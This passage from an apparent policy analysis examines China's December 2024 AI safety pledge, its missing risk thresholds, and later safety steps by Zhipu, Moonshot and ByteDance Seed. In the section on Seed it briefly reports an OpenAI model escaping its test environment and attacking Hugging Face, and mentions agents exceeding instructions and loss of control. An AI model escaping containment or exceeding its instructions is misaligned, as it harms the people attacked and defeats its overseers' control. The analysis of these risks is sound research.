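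Most of this was familiar to the companies. Since 2017 the Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to name a person responsible for security, monitor their systems, encrypt important data, deal with vulnerabilities and have an emergency plan. The first, third and fourth clauses of the pledge apply much the same measures to AI. Data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data, is a more recent concern, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) had already listed it as a risk.

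CAICT also drew on its own work. Its December 2024 risk report sets out four steps: organise governance, identify risks, assess them and respond. The pledge's first clause lists the same steps in mostly the same Chinese terms. The preface to CAICT's January 2026 report traces this line of work to a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and a 2022 safety framework. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reports that the Seoul signatories also agreed to assess risks across the AI life cycle, but by 2024 that phrase was common among risk managers worldwide.

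The open-source promise has no obvious origin, and the Seoul text has no equivalent. The English version refers vaguely to "open-source initiatives", but the Chinese wording means taking appropriate safety measures when releasing something as open source (开源时采取相应的安全措施). Singer pointed out that Chinese companies are especially competitive in open models, so CAICT may have written the line for the companies it wanted as signatories. The line was also easy to accept, because each company decides which measures are appropriate.

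Chinese standards also draw on foreign ideas. Concordia AI summarised four commentaries on TC260's framework by researchers at Chinese institutions. One, from Zhongguancun Laboratory, quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, the Canadian Turing Award winner, and from the Venice meeting of Chinese and foreign scientists. CAICT could have picked up foreign ideas from Chinese documents without reading the Seoul text, and a comparison of wording would not reveal this.

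### The missing thresholds

The Chinese pledge omits several items on the Seoul list, including external red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and labels for AI-generated content. A promise to add labels was probably unnecessary, since the CAC had already published draft rules that would make them compulsory. The more important omissions are the risk threshold and the promise to stop. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted the promise to stop.

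The closest thing to a threshold in the Chinese text is a promise to set "realistic" risk baselines, literally baselines that meet actual needs (符合实际需求的安全风险基线). CAICT did not use the ordinary Chinese word for a threshold, 阈值. In cybersecurity, a baseline is usually a minimum set of protections, such as encryption and up-to-date software on every server. A company could meet such a baseline and still release a model that can help someone build a biological weapon.

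Singer said only that the wish not to seem restrictive "could" account for the difference. Press coverage of Seoul makes the worry easy to understand. ITPro's headline was about companies promising to halt AI development, which a government trying to reassure its technology industry would hardly have welcomed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later wrote that the leaders' immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. This supports Singer's premise, but Singer works at Carnegie, so the two sources are not fully independent.

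One problem with Singer's explanation is that China already restrained AI openly, through its approval system for public chatbots. Officials comfortable with that system would not obviously object to a voluntary threshold for much rarer dangers. They might have objected for somewhat different reasons than the one Singer gives, either because they didn't want new limits on top of the existing ones or because they felt that the state, not the developer, should decide whether to stop a model.

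Party institutions also allowed discussion of thresholds. In a 2025 article on "bottom lines" for AI safety, written with funding from a state research programme, Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, proposed rules on safety thresholds and worst-case scenarios to prevent an AI "Chernobyl accident". A student's article doesn't represent the leadership, and it appeared after the pledge, but Weng submitted it on 9 April 2025, before Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented".

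Less political explanations are also possible. The Seoul Commitments apply only to frontier models, but CAICT wanted signatures from a much wider group. A threshold for help with biological weapons has little relevance to Megvii, which is best known for facial recognition, or to a telecoms operator. CAICT also gave loss of control a fairly low priority as late as November 2025, and in its guidance it advised companies to be flexible about acceptable risk. A drafter with those views might never have considered thresholds, or might have dropped them to get more signatures.

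By 2025, CAICT could grade dangerous abilities. That November it rated 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and Concordia AI reports that it put nine at medium risk and two at high risk. In one test, non-experts produced working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. A threshold depends on this kind of measurement, but CAICT had not attached any consequence to its ratings. All three developers had signed the pledge, which contains no instructions for responding to a high rating.

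Singer's explanation is probably part of the answer. But it depends on officials having rejected thresholds, or on drafters having expected officials to reject them, and there is no direct evidence of either. The broad list of signatories and CAICT's own priorities could explain the omission without any political decision.

If the fear of seeming restrictive was the main obstacle, thresholds should have become easier to include as Xi spoke more openly about risk, but they did not appear in the July 2025 framework. The automatic cut-offs in the November 2026 agent pact are closer to a promise to stop. In Science and Technology Daily, Tencent's Zhu Dianjun also described agents that people can monitor, interrupt and halt. But a company could build all of these ways to stop an agent in the middle of a task and still release any model it liked.

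### The April 2025 formula

The plenum's clause is too short to recognise in later pledges. Xi's April 2025 formula of monitoring, early warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应), from Xinhua's readout, is easier to recognise. If the organisers were turning the leaders' statements into promises, it should appear in the pledges that followed.

The formula is less distinctive than it looks, because the Cybersecurity Law has had a chapter called "Monitoring, Early Warning and Emergency Response" (监测预警与应急处置) since 2017, though with a slightly different word for "response". The December 2024 pledge already included two of the three elements, but only for infrastructure. The test of the formula's influence is therefore whether later pledges added early warning or extended the three elements from infrastructure to AI risks in general.

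| Text | Monitoring | Early warning | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Yes, for infrastructure | No | Yes, for infrastructure |
| Xi's remarks, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expanded framework, July 2025 | Unchanged | No | Unchanged |
| AIIA agent safety commitments, February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agent privacy pact, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
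| Agent development pact, November 2026 | Yes, for agents in operation | No; "forward-looking" risk assessment is closest | No; "joint handling" of risks is closest |

The July 2025 framework is the best test, because CAICT published its full text just three months after the session. It does not contain the formula. CAICT may have left the first five clauses alone because companies had already signed them, but it could have put the formula in the clause it rewrote or the one it added.

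CAICT had certainly read Xi's remarks. In its announcement of the framework, it said it wanted China's AI to develop in a healthy and orderly way "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction" (朝着有益、安全、公平方向健康有序发展), which closely follows a sentence in the April readout. So CAICT borrowed Xi's general slogan for the announcement but left his most concrete safety request out of the promises.

The new seventh clause is closer to other parts of Xi's remarks. He had asked for AI literacy education throughout society and for China to help close the global "intelligence rift". The clause covers both, and its "intelligence divide" translates the same Chinese term (智能鸿沟). Chinese diplomats had used the term before April, so the shared wording doesn't prove copying. If the session did influence the July text, it did so mainly through Xi's remarks on education and international cooperation, and hardly at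 all through his paragraph on risk.

The November 2026 pact partly matches the Party's wording. Besides risk assessment, monitoring and cut-offs, the companies promised to share information about risks and handle them together. These promises could be described as monitoring, warning and response, but only the word for monitoring (监测) is the same. Any engineers planning to run agents safely would probably come up with a similar list on their own.

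The pact's economic language is closer to the leadership's. National Business Daily quotes promises to "serve the real economy" and to bring agents to "thousands of industries" (赋能千行百业). The second phrase also appears in the newspaper's headline about an AI policy that the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued two weeks earlier. Both phrases are so common that the match means little, but the companies were clearly willing to use official language when it served a commercial aim.

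The evidence on the privacy pact is much weaker because only short news reports are available. According to 凤凰网科技, CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, said that companies must control risks throughout the process of collecting, storing and processing data. The report does not mention the April formula, but a reporter summarising a pact in a few lines could easily have left it out.

Government bodies took up the formula more readily, and it appears in the Five-Year Plan and in TC260's documents. However, Concordia AI found that TC260's emergency guidelines refer only briefly to frontier risks. No company pledge whose wording is known contains the full formula, which is moderate evidence against the view that the pledges closely follow the leaders' safety statements.

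Even a perfect match would have been limited evidence, because CAICT could have repeated Xi's phrase out of politeness, as it probably did in its July announcement. A promise that added a new duty, such as warning a named agency when a model showed a dangerous ability, would have been stronger evidence.

The February 2026 agent commitments could still change the result, because the companies signed them days after the closed session at which Xi repeated the formula. If the text contains all three elements, especially in a clause AIIA added at the last minute, it would be the strongest sign so far that a leader's statement on safety directly shaped a company promise.

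## What companies did after they promised

What companies did after the December 2024 pledge does not fit well with either taking it as an instruction from above or signing it for show. Companies following an instruction should have reported on the pledge when asked, changed how they worked, and worried about falling short, while those that signed for show should have done very little. Most signatories reported, but without much detail. The most costly safety measures came in 2026, including one from Moonshot, which had not signed.

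### Eighteen companies report back

CAICT asked the signatories for details of their safety work by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI. In July, 18 of the 22 disclosed a total of 43 practices on a public website. In its January 2026 report, CAICT praises them for doing so on their own initiative, although it had asked them for the details.

Still, 18 out of 22 is a high response rate for a pledge without penalties. Five of the 22 had only just joined, so if the four companies that didn't respond were all newcomers, every original signatory answered. The response rate suggests that companies take CAICT's requests seriously, but not necessarily because of the party. CAICT also tests their models and helps write their industry's standards, so they have practical reasons to stay on good terms with it.

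According to CAICT, the companies described their safety teams, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. The 43 practices average between two and three per company, although the pledge covers six areas. CAICT calls these practices "typical", so it may have published only a selection. Its summary doesn't mention any test results, or any company delaying or changing a model because of what it found.

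CAICT's report also gives examples of safety work by named signatories. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risk, and iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into the platform. Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software components for weaknesses, and Ant Group screens the answers of one of its assistants. This work matches the pledge's promises on risk management and security, but CAICT doesn't credit the pledge for it, and any company that runs AI services for millions of people would have reasons to do it anyway.

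According to the same report, AI safety in large companies usually belongs to a single business unit, which has trouble getting the research, legal and IT departments to cooperate. A company could therefore keep its promise to name a safety leader but give that person little power.

Nobody seems to have checked the disclosures. When CAICT announced the expanded framework in July 2025, it promised to follow up through disclosure and "test verification" (测试验证). Six months later, it still described testing as something industry could do in future to verify the disclosures. None of the four silent companies is known to have faced consequences. If the leadership had ordered the pledge and cared about the result, someone would probably have checked by then.

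### Overdue frameworks and low grades

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed the Seoul Commitments and so promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds by February 2025. AI Frontiers found later that year that none of them had kept the promise.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, the evidence cut-off for the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, and neither company is known to have published a framework since.

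The American companies did better. All five assessed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had published frameworks. The 2026 index links their newer and fuller versions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Chinese law sets no such deadline, so part of the difference may come from regulation rather than how seriously each company took its promise. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before any law required them.

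Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index. All three Chinese companies in the group had signed the December 2024 pledge. The table compares these three with Anthropic, which ranked first.

| Company | Overall grade | Previous grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | D | F | C- | D- | F |
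| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | D- | F | F |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B |

The reviewers criticized all three Chinese companies for publishing neither a safety framework nor a whistleblowing policy, and said their grades "largely" reflected Chinese regulation instead of their own safety leadership. They called it "complete passivity" to leave the most serious risks entirely to government guidance. However, they found Zhipu more transparent than the other Chinese companies, and noted that Alibaba disclosed more than the others about its models' tendency to misbehave.

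The index grades companies partly on measures that aren't in the Chinese pledge, such as tests for catastrophic abilities and protection for whistleblowers, so the low grades don't prove that the companies broke the pledge. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed. The institute relied on public evidence and a survey, which Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer, so Alibaba and DeepSeek may do more than outsiders can see.

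Two comparisons are more useful for working out causes. Signing the foreign pledge in Seoul made no visible difference, since Zhipu, which signed, scored 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Alibaba, which did not, scored 0.87. All three companies got their best grades for current harms, which include privacy and the watermarking of AI-generated content, both of which Chinese regulators already police.

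Concordia AI's own tests show similarly uneven progress. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But it had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so new tests may account for some of the rise.

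Even protections against misuse were weak to begin with. Concordia AI noted that most coding models in CAICT's November 2025 tests lacked sufficient safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

### Three companies go further in 2026

In the second half of 2026, three Chinese developers took safety measures that went beyond filling in a form. Two of the measures concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot take back weights it has released, and users can often train away the safeguards.

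On 14 August, Zhipu warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, only vetted security partners could use the most sensitive features. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

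Zhipu's delay was short, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts its temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. Zhipu had promised in Seoul to use risk thresholds, which would make a release depend on test results. It set the length of this delay in advance, so it was not applying such a threshold.

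Zhipu probably acted on its own initiative, following American practice. It also had something to gain. Alongside the announcement, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which helped people fix their software and advertised how capable the model was.

Moonshot made a larger sacrifice. On 24 October it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. The company removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the simulated environments where the model practised tasks. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a version without these limits, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), relaying Reuters.

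Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend what open-weight models can do in cyberattacks. The restricted model was still better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so the company slowed the growth of this ability without reversing it. But it did knowingly give up some performance, which no signatory is known to have done because of the December pledge.

A regulator may have had some influence on Moonshot's decision to filter its data. The week before, the government had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Moonshot must have filtered its data before it trained the model, so the draft came too late to prompt the decision. But officials had discussed restrictions with major technology companies earlier in the year, and Moonshot could have expected the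 rules.

In August, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). In October, its research unit, Seed, announced a separate department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab. Seed also began looking for 10 safety researchers worldwide (AsiaOne, *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive*, 2026).

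The new department will write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, and work to prevent models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ByteDance's cloud business had promised a specialist safety team 22 months earlier. Seed already had a "Responsible AI" team, which moved into the new department, so the department was not simply a late start on that promise.

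Seed's reasons were mostly commercial, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell. According to *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026), the unit had concluded that safety would decide whether companies could deploy models on a large scale. The article also mentions cyberattacks by escaped agents. That summer, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Chinese regulators may also have influenced Seed, since Concordia AI reported in September that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

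| Measure | Date | Signed the December 2024 pledge? | Likeliest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of 43 practices | July 2025 | Yes | CAICT's request |
| Zhipu delays the GLM-5.3 weights | August 2026 | Yes | The company, following American examples |
| ByteDance's Seed creates a safety department | October 2026 | Yes, through Volcano Engine | Customers' needs and incidents with agents |
| Moonshot limits Kimi's hacking ability | October 2026 | No | The company, perhaps expecting export controls |

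The timing is the best argument that a directive prompted the companies to act. All three acted within 100 days of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July, and Chinese developers had done little of the kind before. The speech may have made it easier for safety staff to get money and attention. But none of the reported reasons mentions Xi, and the much stronger Chinese models and alarming incidents abroad that summer could also explain the timing. Zhipu and Moonshot both focused on hacking, which their own tests had measured, rather than on loss of control, which was new in Xi's speech.

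### Safety as a compliance duty

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society visited Chinese AI labs and officials around the time of that speech. He concludes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that the leading labs generally treat safety as complying with rules, not as a research priority of their own. Developers followed the government's rules, which they found burdensome, but gave almost no attention to the risk of losing control of AI. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

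Some of the people he met blamed American chip restrictions, which they said left labs with too little computing power for testing. This may be partly true, but Chinese labs also have other reasons to want the restrictions lifted.

Graylin doesn't name the labs or say how many he spoke to, so his conclusion is an informed impression. But it agrees with the institute's reviewers and with the report on ByteDance, which notes that most Chinese labs had left safety to their company's general compliance system. Graylin's colleague Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" at the same conference, but his examples come mostly from Shanghai AI Lab and research institutes in Beijing, not from companies. Triolo also found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could legally demand access to a company's model before release.

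If Graylin is right, a leader's speech or a pledge should change company conduct much less than a rule that a regulator enforces. Registration of public AI services is a good comparison because the CAC can keep an unregistered chatbot off the market. By the end of August 2025, companies had registered 538 generative AI services, up from 302 at the end of 2024, and another 263 applications built on them, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）*, a Chinese report on the use of generative AI. The pledge gained five signatories over roughly the same months.

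In 2026 the CAC also ran a campaign against AI abuses, including failure to register, poor content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. The Chinese law firm Merits & Tree reports that in the first phase the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules.

Huawei began checking registration and labelling in its app store, Zhipu built a model to review text and images, and MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies as the company collects and prepares training data. In December 2024, all four had promised to deal with poisoned data, but DeepSeek's change became public as part of a regulator's campaign.

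China has a national standard that sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, translated by CSET as *Cybersecurity Technology*. CSET's translators doubted how far anyone could enforce its stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. The registration system mostly covers content, data and labelling, so a company could meet all its requirements without testing whether a model would resist being shut down.

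### When growth and safety conflict

Party and state leaders have also told companies and officials to spread AI as widely as possible. According to CAICT, the State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims to create a "flywheel" in which new inventions lead to new uses, which lead to further inventions. The initiative also calls for stronger safety capabilities and more adaptable governance, so an official could cite it in favour of either growth or caution.

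Officials have much stronger incentives to promote growth than safety. According to Graylin and colleagues, superiors judge local leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Local governments offer AI companies office space, some computing power and access to senior officials. The safety directives come with no comparable rewards. According to Graylin, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, yet it received the lowest safety grade of the three Chinese companies in the index.

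Companies were already spreading AI quickly before the AI+ Initiative because they wanted customers. By June 2025, two months before the initiative, 515 million people in China were using generative AI, 266 million more than six months earlier. The initiative does not fully explain the spread of AI, just as the Third Plenum decision does not fully explain the pledge, because in both cases much of the activity came first. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that companies obey the growth directives and ignore the safety ones.

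Xi has praised openness and warned about loss of control in the same speech, but a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model's weights may have to choose between openness and safety. Zhipu and Moonshot both looked for a compromise. Zhipu planned to release its weights after two weeks, and Moonshot planned to release a weakened model by 4 November. Safety concerns affected when or what they planned to release, but neither proposed keeping the weights private for good.

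Lab leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models and they kept the models open mainly for business reasons. Foreign demand has become their main source of growth because Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI services. The proposed export controls could change this, though Concordia AI read the draft as "not the end of open weight".

Alibaba has kept some of its models closed despite the Party leadership's enthusiasm for open source. Lab leaders described this as a business decision, not a political or technical one. If a company as prominent as Alibaba can depart from one of Xi's favourite themes when openness is unprofitable, other companies' support for open source is weak evidence that they are following directives.
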